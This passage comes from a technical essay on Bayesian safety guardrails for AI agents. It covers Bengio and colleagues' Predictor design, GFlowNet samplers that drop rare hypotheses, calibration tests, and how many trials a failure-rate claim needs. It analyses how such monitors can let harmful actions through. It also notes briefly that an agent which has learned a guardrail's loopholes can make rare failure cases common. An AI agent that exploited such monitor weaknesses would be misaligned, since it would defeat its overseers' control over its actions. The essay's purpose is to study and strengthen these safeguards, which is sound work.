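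The set's members are also hard to find. A theory with a weight of 0.00005 appears about once in 20,000 draws from a perfect sampler, and it takes about 60,000 draws to see it with 95% probability. Bengio and colleagues show that the set is always finite, but their argument does not rule out an enormous one. If the leading theory has half the weight and α is 4 × 10⁻³², the set can have up to about 10³¹ members. Checking whether one theory belongs also requires the combined weight of every theory ranked above it, so errors in those weights matter too. Training to match the posterior on average does little to help a model find these theories or weight them accurately, because they contribute almost nothing to the average.

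### What the 2026 accuracy argument assumes

The 2026 Predictor tolerates small errors much better because it estimates an averaged probability. Bengio and colleagues argue in the July paper that it will also be accurate, meaning that it approaches the exact posterior, interprets statements in their intended sense, and is "epistemically cautious".

Under Definition 4.2, a Predictor is epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident when the exact posterior is not. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if the Predictor's output is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ, or if the output is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.1, an output of 4% is a failure if the posterior is 30%, but not if it is 9%. The Predictor is cautious at that level if the share of failures among the queries it receives in use goes to zero as training continues, and cautious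 overall if this holds for every ρ.

For a guardrail that allows actions scored below 5%, the relevant level is ρ = 0.1. Outside the failures, any action it allows has a posterior risk of at most 10%. A guardrail against catastrophes might need a threshold of one in a million, and by the same argument, its errors would have to be below one in a million.

The proof of caution takes a few lines because it relies mostly on Assumption 4.13. Under that assumption, when queries are drawn as they will be in use, the share with an error above some shrinking limit goes to zero. Every failure at level ρ involves an error larger than ρ/2, so once the limit is below ρ/2, all failures are among the queries that the assumption makes rare. The assumption gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to work out how much training is enough for a 5% threshold. A separate requirement supports it, that the exact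 posterior be the only minimum of the training objective, but this describes where perfect training would end up. Bengio and colleagues call their accuracy claims asymptotic in data and computation.

Claim 4.18 gives a margin rule for a Predictor with finite training. Suppose the Predictor's error is at most m, except with a small probability β. (The paper writes m as δₙ, which is unrelated to the δ above.) The guardrail can then conclude that the posterior lies between two limits if the output lies between them with m to spare on each side. For example, if m is one percentage point and the output is under 4%, the guardrail can conclude that the posterior is under 5%. This is the same shift as C − γ above.

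The rule is sound but incomplete for rare harms, because m is measured in probability, while the Predictor's guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without an action. If the output is 0.1% and m is one percentage point, the posterior could be as high as 1.1%, which would make the odds about 11 times as high. A small margin in probability can therefore allow an error in log-odds larger than the whole increase the guardrail is supposed to detect.

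The exception probability β is a bigger problem. If an agent proposes a million actions and β is 0.1%, about 1,000 of the estimates may be off by any amount. If 200 of the million actions are dangerous, all 200 could be among those 1,000, and the guardrail could let them all through without contradicting the claim. The δ in Proposition 4.5, by contrast, does not grow with the number of actions.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in Remark 4.15. They call their guarantee "distributional" and note that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to experiments in untested regimes that overturn an established scientific theory. The comparison is weaker for a supervised agent that has learned the guardrail's loopholes, because such an agent can make rare queries common. Bengio and colleagues treat adversarial queries as out of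 scope, although they give reasons to expect some robustness to them.

### Who supplies the size of the error

The margin rule is useful only if someone can put a value on m, and the July paper does not provide a method for doing so. It leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work, and its conclusion lists an explicit estimator of the error in the harm estimate as an engineering direction.

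It does suggest that the Predictor could assess its own estimates. Whether the exact posterior for an action is below 5% is a mathematical fact, fixed by the prior and the data, so one can ask the Predictor how probable the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5%" is. An answer well short of certainty would show that the network is uncertain about the exact posterior. This could be a useful signal, but it comes from the same network. In the server example, a network that leaves out theory C would estimate the risk at 3%, and might also assign a high probability to the true posterior being below 5%. Bengio and colleagues also expect the Explainer to reduce error. Averaging over its intermediate statements removes random variation, but the Predictor assigns all the probabilities, so its systematic errors remain.

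The training loss might also provide an error estimate. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) derives a limit on the KL divergence between a GFlowNet's output and its target from the expected loss, which an engineer can estimate. The limit depends on a coverage ratio, which compares where the mismatch lies with where training takes its samples. If training rarely visits a region that contains much of the mismatch, the ratio is huge and a low loss is little assurance that the output is close to the target. Stevenson and colleagues note that, for their own networks, a small average error over simulated data does not guarantee a small error on the observed dataset. They also prove that when a sampler calls a network repeatedly, feeding each answer into the next call, the result can be almost completely wrong even if the average error is arbitrarily small, because the sampler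 can drift into rare conditions where the network is inaccurate and get stuck there. They report that such errors were less of a concern on their real data.

The most direct way to learn m is to compare the network with a posterior computed by other means. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* for networks that predict missing entries in tables of data after training on synthetic tables. They generated the labels with a small random neural network so that Markov chain Monte Carlo, with 24 chains per dataset, could supply a reference answer. The trained network came very close to the reference across a range of dataset sizes. Most of the remaining error fell on a small share of the inputs, which they think probably came up rarely in training. This is some of the best evidence that something like Assumption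 4.13 can hold on average, and it also shows the kind of exception Remark 4.15 describes.

Without a reference, Hülskamp and colleagues could only train several networks independently and measure how much they disagreed. They prove that the average error of such a group splits into a part that averaging the networks would remove and a part that all of them share. Disagreement measures only the first part. Increasing the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million weights cut the rate at which they chose different answers only from 7.5% to 5.9%. If every network in the group has missed theory C, they will agree and all be wrong. Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the average error, but the margin rule needs an upper bound.

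## Check whether the sampler has missed hypotheses

Agreement between networks is not enough, so a designer needs other ways to find hypotheses that a network has missed. GFlowNets are a good place to start because their training compares the network's output with a score that the designer can compute independently, and researchers have tested them on problems small enough to list every hypothesis.

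### How a GFlowNet learns to sample theories

A common objective for training a GFlowNet to sample theories in proportion to their scores (prior times likelihood) is trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name. For one path from the empty starting point to a finished theory τ, the loss is

loss = ( log [ Z × forward(path) ] − log [ R(τ) × backward(path) ] )²

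R(τ) is the theory's score. The forward term is the product of the probabilities the network gave each step on the path. The backward term is the probability of retracing this path when taking the finished theory apart piece by piece. It is needed because many paths can lead to the same theory. For example, a causal diagram with three arrows can be drawn in 6 orders. Text written from left to right has only one path, so its backward term is 1. Z is a single learned number that estimates the sum of the scores of all theories, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

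If the loss is zero on every path, then Z × forward(path) = R(τ) × backward(path) for each path to a theory τ. The backward probabilities of the paths to τ sum to 1, so summing both sides over those paths gives Z × q(τ) = R(τ). The network therefore samples each theory in proportion to its score. Training repeatedly samples a path, computes its loss and adjusts the network and Z to reduce it.

In the server example, a perfectly trained network would have Z = 0.798. Suppose instead that the network proposes theory C (restarts lose data during a backup) only once in a million draws. A and B then have weights of 0.86 and 0.14, Z settles at 0.698, the sum of their two scores, and the loss on their paths is practically zero. The loss on a path to C is 141, but such paths are so rare that the average loss is only 0.00014. If training samples another 100,000 paths from this network, there is a 90%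 chance that none leads to C. Anyone watching the average loss would think training had finished.

### Why on-policy training can drop a theory

Training is on-policy when the paths come from the network's own current probabilities. In *GFlowNets and variational inference*, Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) prove that in this case, the average training step for the forward probabilities follows the gradient of a KL divergence between the network's distribution over paths and the target. When each theory has only one path, this is

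KL(q ‖ posterior) = sum over τ of q(τ) × log [ q(τ) / P(τ | D) ]

Statisticians call this direction the reverse KL divergence. Each term has the weight q(τ), so a theory that the network never samples contributes nothing. Dropping it raises the divergence only because the other theories then get slightly too much weight. If the network drops a theory with posterior weight w and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − w), or about 0.01 nats for a theory that holds 1% of the posterior. The forward KL divergence, which weights each term by the exact posterior, would be infinite.

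If the sampler misses a theory that has a 1% posterior probability and makes a disaster certain, and the other theories predict no harm, the averaged estimate of harm is zero instead of 1%. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1% would then allow an action that it would have blocked based on the exact posterior.

On-policy training does little to recover hypotheses the sampler has missed. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the network rarely visits hard-to-reach regions, so they contribute little to the gradient and continue to be rarely visited. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points out that the average loss can fall either because the network corrects its errors or because it stops visiting the places where they are large. Standard training leaves the second effect out of its gradient, but the sampling distribution still shifts as the network changes.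 A designer therefore can't tell from a falling loss which of the two has happened.

### Training on other paths

The usual remedy is off-policy training, in which some paths come from another source. The designer can make the network's choices more random, replace some with uniformly random steps, or replay old paths. Trajectory balance allows this without correction because the correct sampler has zero loss on every path.

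Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues measured the benefit on Bayesian structure learning, the task of inferring which causal diagram produced a dataset. They drew only 100 observations from a random diagram so that many diagrams would remain plausible, then compared each sampler's distribution with the posterior over all possible diagrams, which they could compute exactly. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical and about 0.69 nats when they don't overlap.

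| Variables | Possible diagrams | Trajectory balance, on-policy | Trajectory balance, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.022 | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 543 | 0.123 | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.277 | 0.0005 |

With five variables, the on-policy sampler must have misplaced at least a quarter of the total probability. Off-policy training did far better, and its divergence of 0.0005 implies a total variation distance between 0.05% and 3%. That is very good for most statistical purposes. But if all 29,281 diagrams have equal prior probability, the worst-case tolerance for a harm bound with 95% confidence is about 0.0002%, hundreds of times smaller than the low end of that range.

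Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for this task in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. They reported strong agreement with the exact posterior in tests using 20 different five-variable diagrams, with off-policy training on replayed paths and random steps. But they compared the probabilities of features, such as whether an arrow runs from one variable to another. Each of these probabilities is a sum over thousands of diagrams, so it would barely change if the sampler missed a single diagram with 1% of the weight.

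An experiment by Deleu and colleagues on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells illustrates how an average can favor a sampler that misses theories. They scored each method by the average distance between its sampled diagrams and a diagram that biologists had agreed on. BCD Nets, a rival method, got the best score, but its 1,000 samples contained only two different diagrams. The GFlowNet's samples were more varied and got a worse score.

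Deleu and colleagues also found that training became harder as the dataset grew. More data make the posterior more sharply peaked, so adding one arrow can change a diagram's score enormously, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. In a guardrail, the extra data that loosen the harm bound's tolerance can therefore also make that tolerance harder for the network to meet.

### Language models as samplers

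A guardrail for AI agents would have to sample theories expressed in language or code. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) took a step toward this by training existing language models with a GFlowNet objective to sample text in proportion to a given score. They trained on a mix of the model's own samples, more random samples and replayed ones.

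They first tested a case with a known answer by asking GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. After GFlowNet training, the divergence was 0.0000975. A perfectly uniform sampler would show about this much divergence by chance in the 512,000 draws they plotted. Dropping one of the 101 numbers would have produced a divergence of 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the trained model had certainly not lost any. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded every valid number equally, left the distribution heavily skewed.

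In the harder tasks, the model sampled chains of reasoning between a question and its answer, and no one could list all the chains, so Hu and colleagues measured how often the answers were right. On arithmetic problems with five numbers, after training on problems with three or four, the GFlowNet-trained model got 40.7% right, compared with 12.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. When judging whether a sentence from a film review was subjective, it got 71.4% right after 10 labeled examples, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it fell slightly behind with 50 examples.

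These gains are useful but don't measure how close the sampler is to the posterior. A model can answer an arithmetic question correctly after finding one good chain of reasoning and missing all the others. A guardrail is more likely to fail because of a chain it missed. Hu and colleagues say that exploration remains an open problem, and that their method improves inference but doesn't correct errors in the language model's knowledge.

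### Coverage on larger problems

The 2022 experiments worked partly because the space was small enough for random steps to reach everything in it. If a theory takes 100 binary choices to write, a uniformly random path has about one chance in 10³⁰ of producing it, so off-policy training needs a better way than random steps to find the right region.

*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) treats missed regions as a normal outcome of training on large problems, and notes that the loss can look converged while the network is badly wrong about regions it has never found. If the network has a probability ε of reaching such a region, finding it takes about 1/ε draws, which grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way. Larger batches help little because all the paths come from the same biased network.

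Younis and colleagues train up to 64 GFlowNets at once. A small classifier assigns each network its own part of the space, and in one version, networks also send each other paths that fall in another network's part. On a simulated plant-breeding problem with 1,024 best solutions, 64 networks trained this way found only 39% of them, though that was more than the 31% found by 64 independent networks and the 20% found by 64 networks that pooled their gradients. On a test with a few tiny, widely separated targets, adding more networks didn't help, because it was hard to reach any target at all. A dangerous exception to an otherwise harmless theory may be more like this second test, since nothing about similar theories would lead the search there.

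*Boosted GFlowNets* trains networks one after another, each on what the earlier ones missed. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that exploring by adding random steps can waste samples on a region the network has already learned, while the network still misrepresents other likely regions.

A network might assign accurate probabilities to some hypotheses it never visited by generalizing from similar ones. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional explanation for the method's success, but the evidence is mixed. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) found that GFlowNets learn functions with a structure that helps them generalize, but are also sensitive to off-policy training, which is the main remedy for missed hypotheses.

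Some errors persist however well the training explores. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which researchers often use to build diagrams and molecules. These networks can't distinguish certain positions in a graph, so they must give the corresponding steps equal probability. In one constructed case, the two possible results should have had probabilities of 10% and 90%, but the network gave each 50% throughout training. A modified network that also took the result of each step as input learned the correct probabilities. More computing power would not have closed this part of the approximation gap without a change in the network's design.

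*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* shows theoretically that if training covers all paths well enough, the KL divergence in both directions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps, down to a floor set by what the network can represent. A bound on both directions would rule out dropped theories, because the forward divergence is infinite if one is missing. But once the network has dropped a theory, training no longer covers all paths well enough for the bound to apply.

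### How many samples a guardrail needs

Even a perfect sampler can miss a theory at run time, because the guardrail uses only the theories it draws. The chance that n independent draws all miss a theory with weight w is (1 − w)ⁿ. About 3/w draws give a 95% chance of drawing the theory at least once.

| Weight in the sampler | Chance that 100 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
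| 12.5% (theory C, exact posterior) | under 0.001% | 23 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0049% (the bandit's tolerance at the start) | 99.5% | about 61,000 |
| 0.0001% (theory C, after the network has almost lost it) | 99.99% | about 3 million |

Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over 10 sampled chains of reasoning for each review. With 10 draws, the chance of missing a theory with 1% probability is about 90%. Missing it would almost never change a majority vote, but it matters a great deal for a guardrail that looks for the worst plausible case.

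A guardrail can sample its theories once and reuse them for many actions until new data arrive. This reduces the computation per action, but a theory missing from the stored set is missing from the evaluation of all those actions.

Training the sampler on each theory's score multiplied by the harm it predicts would also reduce the number of draws needed. The new scores are 0 for theory A, 0.020 for B and 0.100 for C, so the sampler would draw C 84% of the time, and two or three draws would usually be enough. Bengio's idea of searching for the cautious theory with a learned sampler is similar. Once the network has learned a harmful theory, the sampler needs few draws to produce it, but training still has to find the theory first. The network also has to take the proposed action as an input, because the harm depends on the action.

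### What a designer can check without the exact posterior

When no one can list all the theories, researchers often judge a GFlowNet by the number of high-scoring objects it finds or by the average score of its samples. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues show that these measures can be badly misleading. They tested two variants that sampled from the wrong distribution because their training did not force the network to match the scores. Both variants got 100% on a popular accuracy measure that compares the average score of the samples with the average under the target. A standard GFlowNet that had learned the right distribution got between 81% and 97%. The server sampler that almost never draws theory C would also get 100%, because it draws the high-scoring theory A too often.

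As an alternative, da Silva, Alves and colleagues propose a test called flow consistency in subgraphs. The tester takes a small set of objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities for those objects so that they add up to 1, and does the same with their scores. This cancels the unknown sum of scores over all objects. The tester then measures the total variation distance between the two results and averages it over many sets. When several paths lead to an object, the tester can estimate the sampler's probability by retracing a random sample of them. On two problems with known exact answers, the test's rankings of samplers had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with those based on the true total variation distance, and the test was up to a thousand times faster.

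The test's main weakness is its choice of sets. For the server sampler that has almost lost C, both calculations give 86% and 14% on a set containing A and B, so the distance is zero and the sampler passes. On a set containing A and C, the distance is 14 percentage points. The proof that a distance of zero means the sampler is correct assumes that every set has some chance of being selected. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues draw their sets from the objects at the end of sampled paths, so a hypothesis that those paths almost never reach will almost never be in the test.

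A designer can therefore improve the test by adding theories from other sources, which could include engineers' lists of known ways a backup can fail, a separate search for high-scoring theories, and earlier accidents. For each theory, the designer compares R(τ) with Z × q(τ). For theory C in the badly trained network, the score is 0.100 and Z × q(τ) is 0.0000007, so the network understates C by a factor of roughly 140,000. For that theory, this factor is the e^η in the harm bound. The learned Z can itself be wrong, but the designer can replace it with a cautious value, the exponential of the average of log [R(τ) / q(τ)] over the sampler's own draws. Apart from sampling noise, this value can't exceed the true sum, so any error would make the understatement look larger than it is.

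The loss on such a theory is also more informative here than the total variation distance. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* that the total variation distance can be small while the loss is unbounded. They treat this mismatch as a source of unstable training. For a guardrail, a huge loss on a low-weight theory is a useful warning that the sampler has nearly dropped a theory the plausible set may need.

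Comparing the cautious estimates of Z from several training runs can also reveal a missed theory. If one run gives 0.698 and another gives 0.798, the first has missed something or fitted its theories badly. If both give 0.698, they may still have missed the same theory. Younis and colleagues warn that independently trained networks often settle on the same regions.

It also makes sense to test the first steps most thoroughly. If the network gives an early step half the probability it should have, every theory beyond that step loses half its weight, whereas the same mistake at the last step affects only one theory. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues prove that the damage from a faulty step depends on how much probability passes through it. When they adjusted the loss to account for this, training converged faster on two of four problems and about as fast on the others.

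All of these comparisons need a score that the designer can compute without the network. If theories are programs, the designer can get this score by running them on the data. In the 2026 design, the probabilities come from the Predictor, so checking the Explainer's samples against those probabilities would test only whether the two networks agree. The designer could still write down a known danger as a statement and count how often the Explainer proposes it.

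## Test calibration and know what a passed test shows

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so about one in ten actions given a 10% probability of harm actually cause harm. Testers can check this using cases whose true answer they know, without a score for each theory. In simulation-based inference, they can generate unlimited cases by choosing parameter values and running the simulator on them, then check whether the network recovers those values.

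### Three tests that use simulated truths

A single simulated case proves little, because a correct posterior sometimes puts the true value far out in its tail, and a wrong posterior that is much too wide will usually contain it. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses many simulated cases. Each time, the tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, draws a fixed number of samples from the network's posterior for those data, and records the true value's rank, which is the number of samples that fall below it.

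If the posterior is right, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution, so all ranks are equally likely and their histogram is flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls above or below all the samples, and the histogram is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump, and posteriors shifted to one side produce a slope. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repetitions per bar, so a histogram with 10 bars takes about 200 simulations.

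To test a guardrail, the tester could compare theories by the harm they predict from a proposed action. The true theory would generate the logs, the network would sample theories based on those logs, and the tester would count how many sampled theories predict less harm than the true one. This count is the true theory's rank, and too many high ranks across repeated tests would show that the network understates harm. Most theories would tie because they predict zero harm, but *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) breaks ties at random, which also makes the test work for discrete lists of theories.

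Expected coverage is a more direct measure of overconfidence. The tester finds the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the network's posterior and records how often it contains the true value over many simulated cases. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) does this for levels from 5% to 95% and plots the measured coverage against the level. A calibrated network gives a diagonal line. A curve below the diagonal means the regions are too small, and one above it means they are conservative.

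For a list of theories, the region is the smallest set whose weights add up to 95%. In the server example, a network that never proposes theory C (restarts lose data during a backup) would miss the truth whenever C is true, which is 10% of simulated cases. Its coverage could not exceed 90%, so it would fail the 95% test. But if C had a prior of 0.1%, coverage could reach 99.9% and the network would pass.

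*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). For each simulated case, the tester picks a reference point and computes the fraction of posterior samples that are closer to it than the true value is. If the posterior is right, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. TARP needs only samples and tests all the parameters at once. Lemos and colleagues built a biased posterior that passed the ordinary coverage test, and TARP detected the bias. When they applied TARP to reconstructing a 256-pixel image of a galaxy from a distorted view, 500 simulations were enough to distinguish an exact sampler from a subtly biased one.

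Astronomers now use TARP routinely. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025) reports that its network was neither overconfident nor conservative on 1,986 test cases, and *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) also reports a pass. The supernova paper interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence, which is correct for ordinary coverage but not for TARP. An overconfident posterior usually puts nearly all its samples on one side of the true value, so the TARP fractions cluster near 0 and 1, and the curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. TARP also requires a distance between parameter values, and two theories written as programs have no obvious distance between them.

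### How a calibrated guardrail can allow every harmful action

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are certain to cause harm and the rest are harmless. An estimator that outputs 1% for every action is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of those actions cause harm. But a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow all 100 harmful actions. An estimator that outputs 100% for the harmful actions and 0% for the others is also perfectly calibrated, and with it the same guardrail would block exactly the harmful ones. Both estimators would pass a test that only compares scores with frequencies.

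The constant estimator is calibrated on average, but a guardrail needs per-context calibration, meaning that the estimate for each action matches the exact posterior probability of harm from that action. A restart during a backup should get a different estimate from a restart at any other time if the data support the distinction.

For the same reason, a network that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass a coverage test. The tester draws the true values from the prior, so a region that holds 95% of the prior contains 95% of them. In the server example, the prior chance that a restart during a backup loses data is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 16%. Suppose that after the five clean restarts, a sixth happens during a backup and loses data. The exact posterior then gives an 87% chance that the next restart during a backup loses data, while this network still outputs 16%. The network is still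 calibrated, because 16% of restarts during backups lose data across all the simulated servers.

Lemos and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 500 simulated datasets. The prior passed both the ordinary coverage test and TARP with random reference points, but it failed TARP when the reference points depended on the data. Modrák and colleagues found a similar fix for rank histograms: rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the theory, such as the probability the theory gave to the data. The true theory produced the data, so it usually fits them better than a theory from the prior does, and its ranks pile up at the top.

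Modrák and colleagues show that with such quantities the test can in principle reveal any mismatch, but the tester still has to find a quantity that reveals it. Hermans and colleagues suggest also measuring how much information the posteriors add to the prior. In the example with 10,000 actions, the average log loss is 0.056 nats for the constant estimator and zero for the perfect one, so a scoring rule separates them. But if nothing in the data distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones, 0.056 would be the best possible score, and the tester usually doesn't know whether the data can distinguish them.

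Another option is to test calibration separately within groups, such as restarts during backups. This finds the constant estimator's flaw at once, but only if someone has thought of the right group. There is also a limit to how finely cases can be grouped. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage on average but not exactly for each individual case. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes the same result for continuous inputs, where a method valid for every case and every distribution has to give trivial answers, which for a guardrail would amount to refusing everything.

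### How many trials a claim needs

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Number of trials | Example of a test this size | Rate that zero failures would rule out |
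|---|---|---|
| 500 | TARP on galaxy images | above 0.6% |
| 1,986 | TARP on ionization history | above 0.15% |
| 5,000 | coverage tests by Hermans and colleagues | above 0.06% |
| 3,000,000 | what a one-in-a-million claim requires | above 0.0001% |

Even 3 million trials are likely to be enough only if the guardrail's true failure rate is well below the one in a million that the tester wants to demonstrate. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the tester would see at least one failure 95% of the time. For a 90% chance of seeing none, the true rate has to be nearly 30 times lower.

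Only harmful actions count as trials for the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail allows. To show that this rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmful actions without a miss. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, that takes about 30,000 representative actions. The trials must also be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

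Testing an amortized network on simulated trials takes relatively little computation. Hermans and colleagues used around 200 days of processor time to evaluate an amortized method on their benchmarks, compared with 2,800 for a method that had to start again for each dataset. Real trials take more work because someone has to find out whether each action caused harm. Nobody should run a real trial that could cause catastrophic harm.

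### Overconfidence on standard benchmarks

Hermans and colleagues tested the main methods of simulation-based inference on seven problems, including models of epidemics, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations, with five networks for each amortized method and training size, and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new cases. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with few simulations, but large training sets did not always remove it. Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than those that fit one dataset at a time, which is encouraging for a design like the Predictor. Averaging five networks also gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but the average was sometimes still overconfident.

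They argue that the direction of an error matters more than its size. In their example, a classifier can distinguish an overly narrow posterior from the exact one as easily as it can an overly wide one, but only the narrow posterior wrongly rules out plausible values. Similarly, the harm bound fails only if the network understates the weight of the true theory. Coverage distinguishes these two kinds of error, while a measure such as total variation distance does not.

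Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes changes to training that often make the posteriors either close to calibrated or too wide, and an approach with Bayesian neural networks that reduces overconfidence when simulations are scarce. But *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (Leonte, Huser and Veraart, 2025) reports that existing methods still often miss their stated coverage. On time series with features such as heavy tails and long memory, a standard method even put the peak of the likelihood in the wrong place. Widening the regions would make such an estimate safer but leave it centered on the wrong value.

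The most favorable recent evidence comes from Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *It Just Takes Two*. They trained the part of a network that summarizes the data on sets of only one or two observations, then adapted the rest to larger sets. On a two-dimensional Gaussian problem, the network's posterior stayed close to the exact one for up to 100,000 observations. On a simplified search for a new particle, its posterior was as wide as the one from Markov chain Monte Carlo at 100 observations. These results suggest that a network can approximate a posterior that becomes very sharp, which is useful because Deleu and colleagues had found that a GFlowNet became harder to train as data accumulated. But these problems have only one or two unknown quantities of interest, and the method relies on summarizing the data with a simple average over observations.

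### A network that kept the diagnoses but narrowed the spread

Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, studied amortization on text, which is closer to what a guardrail would handle. For each candidate diagnosis, a language model writes descriptions of imaginary patients, and a sampling algorithm gives more weight to the diagnoses whose descriptions resemble the real case. This takes 15 to 32 seconds per patient. The researchers then trained a small network to imitate the sampler's output. Once the text has been converted to numbers, the network takes 18 microseconds.

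On 669 published case reports covering seven conditions, the network and the sampler agreed on the most probable diagnosis in 97% of cases, and their average probabilities had a correlation of 0.975. However, the network's posterior was too concentrated. The sampler's output includes a spread around each set of probabilities, which shows whether a 60% estimate is well established or could easily have been 30% or 90%. The network's measure of this uncertainty was about two to three times lower than the sampler's. On a separate set of 300 written cases of three mouth conditions, the network's spread almost disappeared.

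The spread matters to a guardrail that should abstain when its own estimate is shaky. On the case reports, abstaining whenever the probabilities were close to even still worked. The network's total uncertainty scored 0.883 at detecting the network's own mistakes, compared with 0.875 for the sampler, where 0.5 is chance. The training method may also be partly responsible for the loss of spread, because Sharma and colleagues' formula scores the network against the average of each of the sampler's posteriors, which carries no information about the spread.

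A different result from the same study is more worrying. Another version of the slow sampler misdiagnosed 12 of the 300 mouth cases, and all 12 were the most dangerous kind of error, a cancer mistaken for a mucocele, which is a harmless cyst. The set included 100 cancers, so the sampler missed 12% of them. It gave the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 89%, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would have missed most of these errors. Yet its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was only about 0.02 on this set when averaged over the six language models in the study, because there were too few errors to affect the average much.

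### Language-model probabilities inside Bayes' rule

A designer might feed an existing language model's probabilities into Bayes' rule instead of training a Predictor. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested a similar approach on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court had found a violation in half of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and gave an overall probability of a violation, plus a score for each paragraph. A pipeline then combined the paragraph scores, mainly by multiplying the odds as if each paragraph were independent evidence. The table gives the calibration error.

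| How the final probability was made | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's overall probability | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Simple average of the paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Bayesian fusion of the paragraph scores | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The models' ability to rank cases declined much less, from 0.830 to 0.816 for Claude and from 0.851 to 0.783 for GPT-5.5, on the same kind of scale as the clinical results. The fused scores could therefore still be used to select cases for human review, but not to run a filter with a fixed threshold.

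Saka blames the prior. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the full set of cases, and the fusion formula uses that rate as its prior, so it treats a paragraph as evidence of a violation only if the paragraph's score is above 0.898. In one case where the Court had found a violation, Claude gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. Five of the scores were below 0.898, so the formula counted them as evidence against a violation and put the probability of a violation at 12%.

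A better prior alone would not have fixed this. Even starting from 50%, the same formula turns the nine scores into odds of about 5 million to one in favor of a violation, because it still counts overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence. The study is a reason to distrust a guardrail that applies Bayes' rule to scores from a model that never learned to supply likelihoods. It is not evidence against the Predictor, which is meant to avoid both errors by learning the posterior directly.

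Saka also ran into the shortage of rare cases, which in a guardrail are the harmful actions. One procedure set a threshold that should have exceeded its error limit in at most 5% of runs. For the rarer outcome, no violation, it exceeded the limit in 46% of runs, even with all 1,000 test cases, only about 100 of which had that outcome.

### From a few parameters to theories of the world

The negative results probably carry over to guardrails better than the positive ones. Hermans and colleagues found overconfidence in problems with at most three unknown parameters, a known simulator and a true value that always came from the prior. They expect similar or worse behavior with more parameters, and estimating the probabilities of world theories is harder in every respect. The positive results depend on the same favorable conditions. For example, Lemos and colleagues could check 256 parameters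 against an exact sampler only because they chose a Gaussian prior.

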